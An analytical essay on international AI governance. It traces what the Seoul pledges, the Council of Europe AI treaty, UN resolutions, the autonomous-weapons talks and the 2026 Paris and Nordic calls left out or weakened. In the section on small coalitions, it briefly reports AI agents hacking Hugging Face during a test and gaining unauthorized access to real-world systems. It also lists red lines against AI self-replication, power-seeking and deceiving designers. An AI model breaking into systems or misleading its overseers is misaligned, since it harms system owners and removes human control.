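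The thresholds did change some behaviour before then. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent. In both cases the company added protections and released the model, as the Seoul pledge requires when safeguards are adequate. The company decides whether they are adequate.

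### How researchers scored the pledges

Two studies from 2025 measured how well companies kept their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned the eight promises of 2023 into a detailed scoring sheet and scored sixteen companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

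A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, because the researchers scored public evidence and security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences. The finding is a stronger criticism of the pledge, which didn't require companies to give outsiders any way to check this promise.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, scored the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published under the Seoul pledge by late 2025. The other eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, although they had promised to do so before the Paris summit. The study used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best practice from all twelve would have reached only 52 per cent.

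The criteria go well beyond what companies promised in Seoul, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. SaferAI also campaigns for stricter rules. Its most useful finding is that companies generally didn't put a number on the risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. The Seoul pledge left both decisions to the companies, and many seem to have left them to whoever is in charge when a dangerous model arrives.

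### Is delegation a good bargain?

Those who defend letting companies set their own risk limits argue that the science changes too fast for a fixed limit and that models differ too much for a common one. A common limit might also be weak, since the least willing party would have to accept it.

This last argument is stronger than it looks. On the earlier scale from 0 (no rule) to 10 (very strict), a party that wants 10 and a party that wants 2 can agree only on a rule below 4. If each sets its own rule, the first adopts 10 and the second adopts 2. The average is 6, better than 4 for something like incident reporting, where every extra report helps. But someone who wants a weapon will look for the model with the laxest rule, so protection against that risk falls from almost 4 to 2. Delegation is therefore least suitable for the misuse risks on which the parties might most easily have agreed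 a common rule.

The strict party may not stay at 10 either. The conditions that Google DeepMind and OpenAI added concern what competitors do, as does Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise. Some revisions do respond to new knowledge about the danger or about safeguards, but most would if scientific progress were the main reason for flexible limits. A common limit would reduce the pressure from competitors, while delegating limits to companies leaves each one exposed to it.

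Differences between models are a good reason to let companies choose their own methods, but not necessarily their own risk limits. In aviation, American and European regulators require that catastrophic failures happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers choose how to show that their designs meet that limit. Regulators could set the limit because they had decades of accident data and components they could test separately. Nobody can yet calculate the probability that a frontier model will help cause a catastrophe, so the same number in an AI standard would look rigorous but be unenforceable. A standard could still require all developers to stop at the same observable result, such as a model that reliably guides novices through the hardest steps of making a weapon.

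Medical devices are the best precedent for letting companies set the acceptable level of risk, since JTC 21's draft AI standard uses almost the same sentence as the medical standard. But most of the checks that make this tolerable in medicine do not yet exist for AI. The manufacturer of a risky medical device usually has to satisfy an independent body before selling it, and separate standards limit particular hazards, such as electric current that leaks into a patient. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products may assess themselves, and Europe has no comparable standards yet for particular uses of AI.

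## Who is exempt? Military and private-sector exclusions in treaties and UN texts

International texts on AI often exclude military and security uses, and one treaty came close to excluding private companies too. When a treaty doesn't apply to armed forces, its negotiators don't have to decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill. The usual defence is that the excluded uses belong in another forum with the right experts and members. Those forums have had several years to act, so their record is a fair test of that defence.

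### How companies became optional

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. On 17 May 2024 it adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. A committee negotiated the text from June 2022 to March 2024 (European Commission, 2025). The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part although they are not members.

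The committee's main drafts are public and are good evidence of what changed. Stoyanova (2025) traced those changes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* and asked the secretariat for the governments' negotiating positions, which it would not release. Most evidence of who wanted the changes therefore comes from press reports.

| Version | Private companies | National security | National defence |
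|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered like public bodies | Laws may restrict some individual rights | Excluded |
| January 2023 | Covered, mainly in essential services | Laws may restrict some individual rights | Excluded |
| July 2023 | Not mentioned in the article on scope | Exceptions allowed if existing law permits them | Same as national security |
| December 2023 | Three options | Four options | Exclusion proposed |
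| Final, May 2024 | Each party must address the risks but chooses how | Parties need not apply the treaty | Excluded |

The first version, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covered activities involving AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It banned some practices, such as unfair social scoring that determines who gets essential services.

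Within weeks, Japan objected that the bans and several other articles were too ambitious, according to the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Malta wanted rules on social scoring but thought they didn't belong in a text about a technology. Only seven member states commented, two of them from the EU. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a Euractiv report that the European Commission had told EU governments in August to stay out of the talks for the time being, which may be one reason so few commented. The January 2023 draft has no article on banned practices.

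That draft, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), kept the phrase about public and private actors but concentrated companies' duties on essential services such as health, housing and finance. In July, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped the phrase and applied to any AI system that might interfere with human rights, without specifying who ran it. Stoyanova regards this as the end of direct regulation of companies, partly because the draft also dropped the definitions of AI "provider" and "user". The literal wording of the new article could still have covered companies, and the chair had marked it as a proposal that the committee had not yet discussed.

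The disagreement became visible in December 2023, when the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft treaty with three options for covering private companies. Under option A, the treaty would apply to a recruitment firm that uses AI to reject job applicants just as it would to a ministry. Under option B, it would apply directly only to public authorities and those acting for them, and each government would take "appropriate steps" about the firm. Option C began like option A, but an accompanying clause let governments "address progressively" the risks from private companies.

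In early 2024 the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain were threatening not to sign if the treaty applied to companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. They wanted governments to be able to opt their companies in, while the EU proposed letting governments opt them out. Under the EU's proposal, a government that wanted to exempt its companies would have to do so openly, whereas under an opt-in they would be exempt unless it acted.

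National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* reports that the Europeans wanted American support because the leading AI companies are American, but feared that letting the United States exempt those companies would fundamentally weaken the treaty. Three technology trade groups urged the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, not to support binding requirements for the private sector, according to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*.

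The final text requires each party to apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the obligations. According to the explanatory report that Stoyanova quotes, the other measures can include voluntary ones, so a government could perhaps cite a pledge like the one American companies made to the White House in 2023.

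This is close to what the least-willing-party view predicts. Governments whose signatures the EU wanted objected to a clause, threatened to stay out and got a weaker one. But they didn't get everything they asked for, since a pure opt-in would have let a government leave its companies out altogether. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, therefore overstates the result a little in saying that the treaty exempts most private-sector activities. The EU's data-protection supervisor called the weakened text a "missed opportunity", according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*.

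The concession brought in signatures. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay, the EU and eleven Council of Europe members, including Britain, had signed the treaty, but none had ratified it. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. As with the Paris climate agreement, weaker wording got the United States to sign but could not guarantee what it would do afterwards.

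The dispute over companies mattered less for the highest-stakes risks than it might seem. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the first draft's preamble names dangers such as mass surveillance and election interference, but not biological weapons or loss of control. One provision in the first draft might still have affected frontier developers. It required governments to provide for the possibility of suspending or banning AI systems that posed unacceptable risks to rights or democracy. The final text only requires them to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban on certain uses. A government can avoid even that duty for its companies by choosing "other appropriate measures" for them.

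### Defence was out from the start

The first draft excluded national defence before governments sent in their comments. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside the organisation's remit, so the chair had little choice and no government needed to make threats to get the exclusion. This fits the view that omissions depend on who drafts a text, or more exactly on which organisation drafts it.

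Japan doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between civilian and military AI while a system was still in design and development, because AI is generally a dual-use technology. A company might train one model and sell it to a hospital, a police force and an army. If the exclusion depends on purpose, it is unclear whether the treaty covers the training. Japan also asked how "national defence" differed from "national security", which has a broader meaning.

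The treaty's first two drafts had no general exception for national security, but they let governments restrict a few individual rights, such as human review of an AI decision, where necessary and proportionate. By December 2023 the draft had four versions of a much wider exception. One would have allowed any measure that a government itself "determines" to be necessary for national security. Another would have let governments restrict parts of the treaty only where AI was necessary to protect "essential" security interests.

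Under the final text, a party need not apply the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, which no longer have to be "essential". Non-governmental organisations had argued against a blanket exemption in a statement that ECNL, a European non-profit law centre, publicised. The exemption is not a blanket one, because the activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, but states already had that obligation.

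The European Union probably wanted this exception, as did the United States and its allies. Although the EU fought to keep companies in the treaty, it seems to have helped exclude security services. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* attributes the carve-outs for national security, defence and law enforcement to the European Commission's wish to match the EU AI Act. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states.

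If a border police force and an intelligence agency use the same face-recognition system, the treaty may apply to the police but not to the agency, depending on how the government classifies the work. The European Court of Human Rights can still examine surveillance by Council of Europe members under older law, and it has ruled on mass interception of communications. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada, Japan or Israel.

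Further agreements are unlikely to fill the treaty's gap on defence, because the Council of Europe's statute would exclude defence from those too. The treaty's defenders can still answer that it is only a first step, since the final text allows for further agreements. According to Stoyanova, the committee that studied the idea in 2020 recommended considering a framework convention partly because states would be more willing to commit to broad principles. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) accepted that negotiators had to accommodate different legal and political traditions, which made many provisions "very general and abstract".

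### Two tracks at the United Nations

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first general resolution on AI. The United States had led the drafting. The resolution covered only AI systems "in the non-military domain", so its provisions on safe and trustworthy AI did not extend to weapons or military planning.

Governments separated military AI from the rest of AI governance more openly that September, when they adopted the Pact for the Future and its annex, the Global Digital Compact. In the Compact, they promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The Pact itself called on governments to continue assessing the risks of military AI and to continue talks about autonomous weapons. Military AI was therefore still covered in a related text, unlike the risk thresholds that were dropped from the Paris summit statement.

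In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. Both cover only non-military AI. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish peace-research institute SIPRI, describes a "clear separation" between military and civilian AI within the UN.

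| General Assembly resolution | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | Adopted without a vote | | |
| Lethal autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| AI in the military domain, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |

The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against both military resolutions. If the Panel's mandate had included military AI, one of them might well have demanded a vote on that mandate too. The resolution would probably still have passed by majority, but the new bodies would have started work with two major military powers opposed to them.

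The Panel still addressed most of the highest-stakes risks despite the exclusion. In June 2026 it warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether the systems act alone or people misuse them, according to Johnson's UN News report *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The Panel's mandate does leave out governments' own strategic use of AI.

It also did not stop people from talking about weapons. When António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, he spoke of civilian AI chips moving to the battlefield and of "killer robots". But the Dialogue's task is to "discuss international cooperation" and "share best practices and lessons learned", so countries were not there to negotiate binding rules, even for civilian AI. On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight,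 Al Jazeera reported. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, about halfway to that deadline.

In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, Javadi treats the exemptions in the European treaty as a bad sign for the UN, where future efforts may not produce a binding treaty. The comparison is reasonable but may understate the UN's difficulty. The Council of Europe's negotiators mostly came from democracies with similar legal principles, and they still needed an exception for security and a choice of how to regulate companies. UN negotiators would also need to satisfy Russia and China.

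### What the weapons talks have done

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. For example, a drone might patrol an area and attack any vehicle it classifies as a tank. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that restricts or bans particular arms. An expert group open to the treaty's parties has led the discussions since 2017. It decides by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block a decision.

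These talks are the best test of whether military AI, once excluded from other agreements, is dealt with elsewhere. The forum has the right members, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. In 1995 its members succeeded in banning laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had come to rely on them.

The group's task from 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". Its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, kept the proposed elements in a "rolling text" that he revised as talks went on. Bruun and colleagues describe broad agreement on some points, including that international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war) applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. Support was also growing for banning weapons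 that nobody could use lawfully and restricting the rest.

The hardest arguments were about which weapons the text should cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", which is in the group's mandate. Most other states wanted to delete it, because the rules might otherwise not cover a weapon that blinds people or destroys a power station. The group considered a compromise, based on a suggestion by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), to keep the word but add that weapons without lethal effects were not excluded.

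A similar dispute concerned the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore wanted the text to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, Britain and others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that listing both could narrow the text too much. Under the narrower definition, if one AI system identified possible targets and a drone then chose among them and attacked, a government might argue that the rules did not cover the drone. India's side worried that the wider definition would cover guided missiles, which armies have used for decades.

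Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a 3 September 2025 revision of the text's first section, which deals with the definition of autonomous weapons, and further suggestions for that section from the next day. So the forum, which took up these weapons because other texts had excluded them, spent much of its time on what its own text would exclude.

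The text's wording on human control is an example of constructive ambiguity. Some states had long argued that the law requires "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, while others thought the human role should depend on the circumstances. Most states endorsed the chair's proposed wording, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but supporters of a binding treaty did not win agreement that it was a legal duty. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that existing law already implies this requirement, whereas the United States regarded it as useful guidance on how to comply. India and Israel had reservations about the phrase itself.

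The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks in a UN transcript. The convention's review conference in November was to decide the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

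The conference did not agree on a treaty mandate. On 21 November it gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument, and postponed the decision on whether the instrument will be binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in *The Guardian*, describes an all-night session that ended just before 5 a.m. without overcoming Russia's objections. Jurist attributes the result to both Russia and the United States. Both accounts can be right, because Russia argued that existing law was enough, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and either could have blocked a treaty mandate alone under the consensus rule.

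The outcome matches Underdal's law almost exactly. Around a hundred states would have gone further, but the conference adopted what the least willing could accept. Supporters of the first-step view also have some evidence, since the mandate has changed from formulating elements of an instrument to developing the instrument itself. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

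The group's record gives little reason for optimism about the next two years. *The Guardian* noted that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Its parties added a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war. The same consensus rule will apply when the new mandate ends, so a government that wants a non-binding text in 2028 can block anything else.

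### What falls between the forums

Leaving military AI out of civilian texts was reasonable if the alternative was no text. A human-rights committee in Strasbourg has little expertise in military targeting, and governments that rejected rules for companies were very unlikely to accept rules for their armies. The exclusions also probably removed less than they appear to, because Russia and the United States could have refused a strong military clause in any treaty.

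But sending a subject to another forum can hold back work elsewhere, even when that forum is active. Bruun and colleagues found that the Geneva weapons talks had made states cautious in other forums. In May 2025, 96 states met in New York to discuss autonomous weapons, including police use and the danger that armed groups might obtain them, which the Geneva talks largely leave aside. That December, the General Assembly passed a resolution that encouraged "further exchanges" but scheduled none. No state could have vetoed a stronger resolution, but the majority held back to wait for the Geneva talks, and the group meeting there has now asked for two more years.

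The table applies the test to each excluded use.

| Excluded use | Where it could go instead | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons in war | The weapons talks | Agreed report; no binding rules |
| Other military AI, such as software that recommends targets | General Assembly | A report by the secretary-general and a decision to hold informal exchanges |
| AI in nuclear launch decisions | General Assembly | Non-binding appeals to keep humans in charge |
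| AI for intelligence and surveillance | National law and human-rights courts | Depends on the country |
| Private companies | National law, or the EU AI Act | Depends on the country |

The forum has done serious work on autonomous weapons, so the exclusion should not be read as a way to avoid the subject. Governments are at an earlier stage on other military uses. The General Assembly asked for a report on them in 2024 and, after receiving it, scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. Only 31 states sent views for that report, compared with 73 for a similar exercise on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues read this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject.

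The delay matters because the wider subject may include graver dangers. An attack by a single autonomous drone can be a terrible crime, but it can't by itself kill millions. AI that gives commanders mistaken warnings or shortens the time they have to decide could start or escalate a much larger war. States raised miscalculation and unintended escalation in their submissions to the secretary-general.

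Nuclear weapons are the clearest gap. The weapons talks can't deal with AI in launch decisions, because their convention covers conventional arms. In his 2025 report, Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already affirmed this principle for their two countries at a bilateral meeting in November 2024, but no treaty requires either country to follow it.

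## Do omitted items return in smaller coalitions, expert reports and laws?

In the autumn of 2026, two small groups of governments issued calls on AI. Both texts deal with human control over AI systems, which the New Delhi declaration had left out in February, but neither mentions nuclear launch decisions. Norway and Finland led the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September as world leaders gathered at the UN. Seven weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and companies signed. The Government of the Netherlands published the full text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

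### What came back

| Item | September call | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Named as a focus of shared evaluation work |
| CBRN weapons | Not mentioned | Named, with cyber misuse |
| Testing | "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
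| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms", including during training |
| Incident reports | "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting |
| Capability thresholds | States would meet when models cross them; no levels set | None |
| International body | UN members should "explore creating" one | None; a role for the existing network of institutes |

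The September signatories asked more of governments. Their proposed institution would set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when a model crosses a threshold. The proposal revives the idea behind the Seoul ministers' promise but, unlike that promise, it sets no date and doesn't say what the thresholds should measure. Testing would be "mandatory", but companies would write it into their own safety protocols, so it isn't clear who would compel a company that refused.

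In the Paris Call, most of the conditions apply to what developers must do. One sentence says they will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that lets no outsider test its models could argue that this is its existing practice. Another passage promises "strict compliance" with safety standards and independent evaluation. But the standards are those that national authorities have "established or recognized", so the promise adds little in a country that has no such standards.

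The shutdown promise is the strongest new item. Developers "commit" to it, and it covers training and internal use, which outsiders can't observe. It applies only to operations "within their control", which reasonably excludes copies of a model that other people have downloaded, since the developer can't switch those off. But on downloadable models in general, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards. The signatories included Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which both publish such models.

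Incident reporting got the weakest treatment. The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

Neither call sets a common risk limit or a deadline. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September call but wanted much more. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), he asked every country to require licensing, make companies legally liable and their executives criminally liable, and halt AI systems that improve themselves. Of these, only liability appears in the Paris Call, where governments "recognize the need" to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage.

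### Who signed, and when

The September call launched with 22 signatories. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the other 21 came from 20 countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The next day, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries. Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) put the total at about 30 by 2 November.

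The United States, China, India, Japan, Britain and France did not sign at first. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* said on 23 September that France's missing signature did not mean it was opposed. It is unclear whether France was among the later signatories.

Published lists of the Paris Call's signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society signatories. The Dutch government's page, dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The call was open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra states but not the missing company. If the Dutch list is right, Britain signed after refusing to sign the 2025 Paris statement and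 staying out of the September call.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The two lists of countries help explain the two texts. None of the September governments hosts one of the most advanced AI companies, so mandatory testing would have placed almost no burden on them. The Paris Call, which OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, made testing conditional. We would expect this pattern if a clause's survival depends on how much it burdens the parties.

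But Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. They asked for an international institution in September and accepted a declaration without one in November, so the omission is unlikely to have come from them. It could equally have come from the companies or from France, the host. According to Aguirre, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the UN Security Council on 23 September that they wanted international cooperation, common testing standards and better incident disclosure, so they seem less likely to be responsible for the weak passage on incidents. France left risk thresholds out of its 2025 summit statement, and the Paris Call omits them too. The Call's list of earlier efforts includes the companies' promises in Seoul but not the ministers'.

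The copies show one small sign of editing. In the Dutch copy and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want rapid results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian copy lacks "verification". Somebody may have added the word late or removed it, or an official in Ottawa may have posted the wrong file.

### Small groups or alarming incidents?

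As the summits grew from 28 countries to 87, their declarations stopped covering extreme risk, and in September about twenty governments restored part of that coverage. This seems to support starting with a small group of committed states, but events after February may also explain the change. That summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, and the September signatories wrote that capable systems had been "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

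The recent incidents seem to explain the content of the September call better than the group's smaller size does. The call describes AI systems that get round safeguards and break into computers, as had just happened. It does not mention chemical or biological weapons, which were near the top of the Seoul ministers' list in 2024, although at least nine of the September governments had joined that list. If a smaller group had simply freed governments to repeat what they had wanted all along, the call should have repeated the Seoul list, including those weapons.

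Five days before the launch, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quoted Støre on what prompted him. He said he had contacted colleagues abroad because he found it thought-provoking that the leaders of three large American AI companies were warning about their own industry. He added that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

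Hugging Face is a rarer kind of evidence because it took a position both before and after AI agents hacked it. In 2025 it asked the drafters of the EU code to make assessing the risk of loss of control optional. In November 2026, after the hack, it signed the Paris Call, a declaration that names loss of control. The comparison isn't exact, since the code requires companies to assess the risk and the Paris Call requires much less. Still, Hugging Face looks like party B in the earlier example, whose objection disappears once its own estimate of the danger rises.

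The argument that group size matters rests mainly on the United States. In the week of the September call, President Donald Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. A declaration that needed his signature could not have proposed an international institution, however worried other governments were. Incidents can raise many governments' estimates of the risk without changing the estimate of the government that matters most, and then only a group that excludes the reluctant government can publish a strong text.

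Small groups had also named extreme risks before the incidents. In March 2026 The Elders, an organisation of former statesmen and other public figures, published a declaration by AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of government. They warned that the biological, chemical and nuclear risks of putting commercial AI into weapons "could be catastrophic". Retired leaders have no office to put at risk by issuing such a warning, so the declaration is weak evidence of what governments in office would have signed that spring.

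The incidents and warnings probably prompted the September call and shaped what it describes, while the membership explains how far its demands could go. Who drafted it may also have mattered. Norway and Finland had not been among the countries that signed at Bletchley, and no earlier host had made control the focus of its text. Separating these causes would require a large summit held after the incidents, and there hasn't been one yet.

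Signing these texts also commits governments to little. Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, quotes Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, who pointed out that the September call contains no obligations or sanctions and described it as a promise to want to make rules. The AI researcher Morten Goodwin made the related point that a prime minister's signature doesn't control what an American company develops. Both are right, but the New Delhi declaration also had no sanctions and still left these items out, so weak legal force can't be the whole reason governments were willing to name them in September.

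### Advocates leave things out too

Campaigners who want firm limits face the same drafting problem when they collect signatures. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) quotes its central demand, an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". The signatories wanted the lines in force by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out that they did not say what the lines should be.

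The signatories did list dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and human-rights violations. A long list of dangers makes a statement easier to sign, since each reader finds a familiar worry in it. But an economist worried about jobs and a scientist worried about pandemics may want to forbid different things, so listing prohibitions makes a statement harder to sign. The campaign's website gave possible examples of prohibitions separately, so its organisers had clearly thought about specific limits. They included CeSIA, the French group that complained that the Paris Call was too weak.

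Another group of scientists had already named its limits. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading researchers from China and Western countries. After meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they published five red lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- None should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence".
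- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyber-attacks on its own.
- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross the other four lines.

According to Transformer, many people signed both statements, including senior Chinese scientists such as Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu. These people evidently had no objection to naming red lines, so the later call left the red lines out either because other signatories objected or because the organisers expected them to. Hostility to regulation can't explain the difference, since both texts came from people who wanted limits.

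The IDAIS group was small and its members worked in the same field, but it included both sides of the Chinese–Western divide, the national divide that most worries governments. This suggests that the divide is easier to bridge when no participant is responsible for a country's companies or armed forces. The scientists went further than the 2025 call by naming the prohibited conduct, but they left open how to measure it. A regulator would still have to decide when an AI system's influence grows "unduly", or how much help with a weapon is substantial. A company would need to know these thresholds before releasing a model.

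Unlike both governmental calls of 2026, the 2025 call set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for governments to agree on red lines. They have not agreed on any such red lines.

### A report that can record a disagreement

The International AI Safety Report avoids much of this problem because no government has to adopt its contents. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Participating countries and organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the experts who write the report have full discretion over its content.

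Expert reports can present a disagreement as a finding. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, stated that expert opinion on loss of control varied greatly. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. A negotiator facing those three groups would look for a phrase they could all accept, such as "unintended issues of control", and a reader of that phrase would not learn that the experts disagreed.

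The report, a joint assessment of the evidence paid for by governments, came out less than two weeks before France's summit statement in Paris. The statement included none of the report's material on extreme risk. Governments that had funded the report were free to leave its findings out of the declaration.

More than 30 countries and international organisations backed the second edition in February 2026, including Britain, China and the EU. The United States had been named as a supporter of the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine. Its absence weakened the report's political standing, but the report's rules would not have allowed it to have a chapter removed in return for its support.

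The report has omissions of its own. The 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and no longer has separate sections on those subjects. A narrower scope is defensible in a long report on a fast-moving field, but the change resembles what happened to discrimination in the EU code. Bengio helped write both texts and governments could veto neither, so the focus on the gravest risks reflects the writers' own priorities.

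#### The climate panel's experience

In climate science, governments do approve some of the wording of expert reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes long reports by scientists, each with a short summary for policymakers. Governments accept the chapters as a whole but approve the summary line by line, by consensus.

In April 2014, government delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on cutting emissions. The scientists' draft had figures that grouped emissions by countries' income and showed rapid growth in upper-middle-income countries such as China. Some governments objected, with the Paris climate negotiations a year and a half away, and the figures were removed. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins, a lead author of the chapter on international cooperation, complained that almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject was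 also removed. In a public letter to the organisers, he explained that delegates would approve only wording that made no government uncomfortable.

The deleted figures stayed in the full report. This case is unusually informative because the two texts had the same authors and evidence and differed mainly in how they were approved. Lack of space doesn't explain the removal, since the scientists had included the figures in their own draft of the summary.

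Not every author thought the governments were wrong. Navroz Dubash and two colleagues, who had also worked on the report, argued in *Science* that sorting countries by income was a choice with political consequences. Grouping them by region, or counting emissions per person, would have suggested a different view of who should pay. Governments may also find it harder to dismiss conclusions they have approved, an advantage the AI report does not have.

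Readers can see what consensus removed from an IPCC summary by comparing it with the underlying chapters, but they have to depend on leaks to learn what the New Delhi negotiators dropped. Publishing an expert draft alongside every negotiated declaration would take very little effort and would let readers make the same comparison for the AI summits.

### What majorities keep

Laws can also lack the items that consensus texts lose, even though a legislature can pass a bill over the objections of the companies it regulates and of a large minority of its own members. Since 2024, the legislatures of California and New York have each approved a ban on releasing dangerous models, but neither ban became law.

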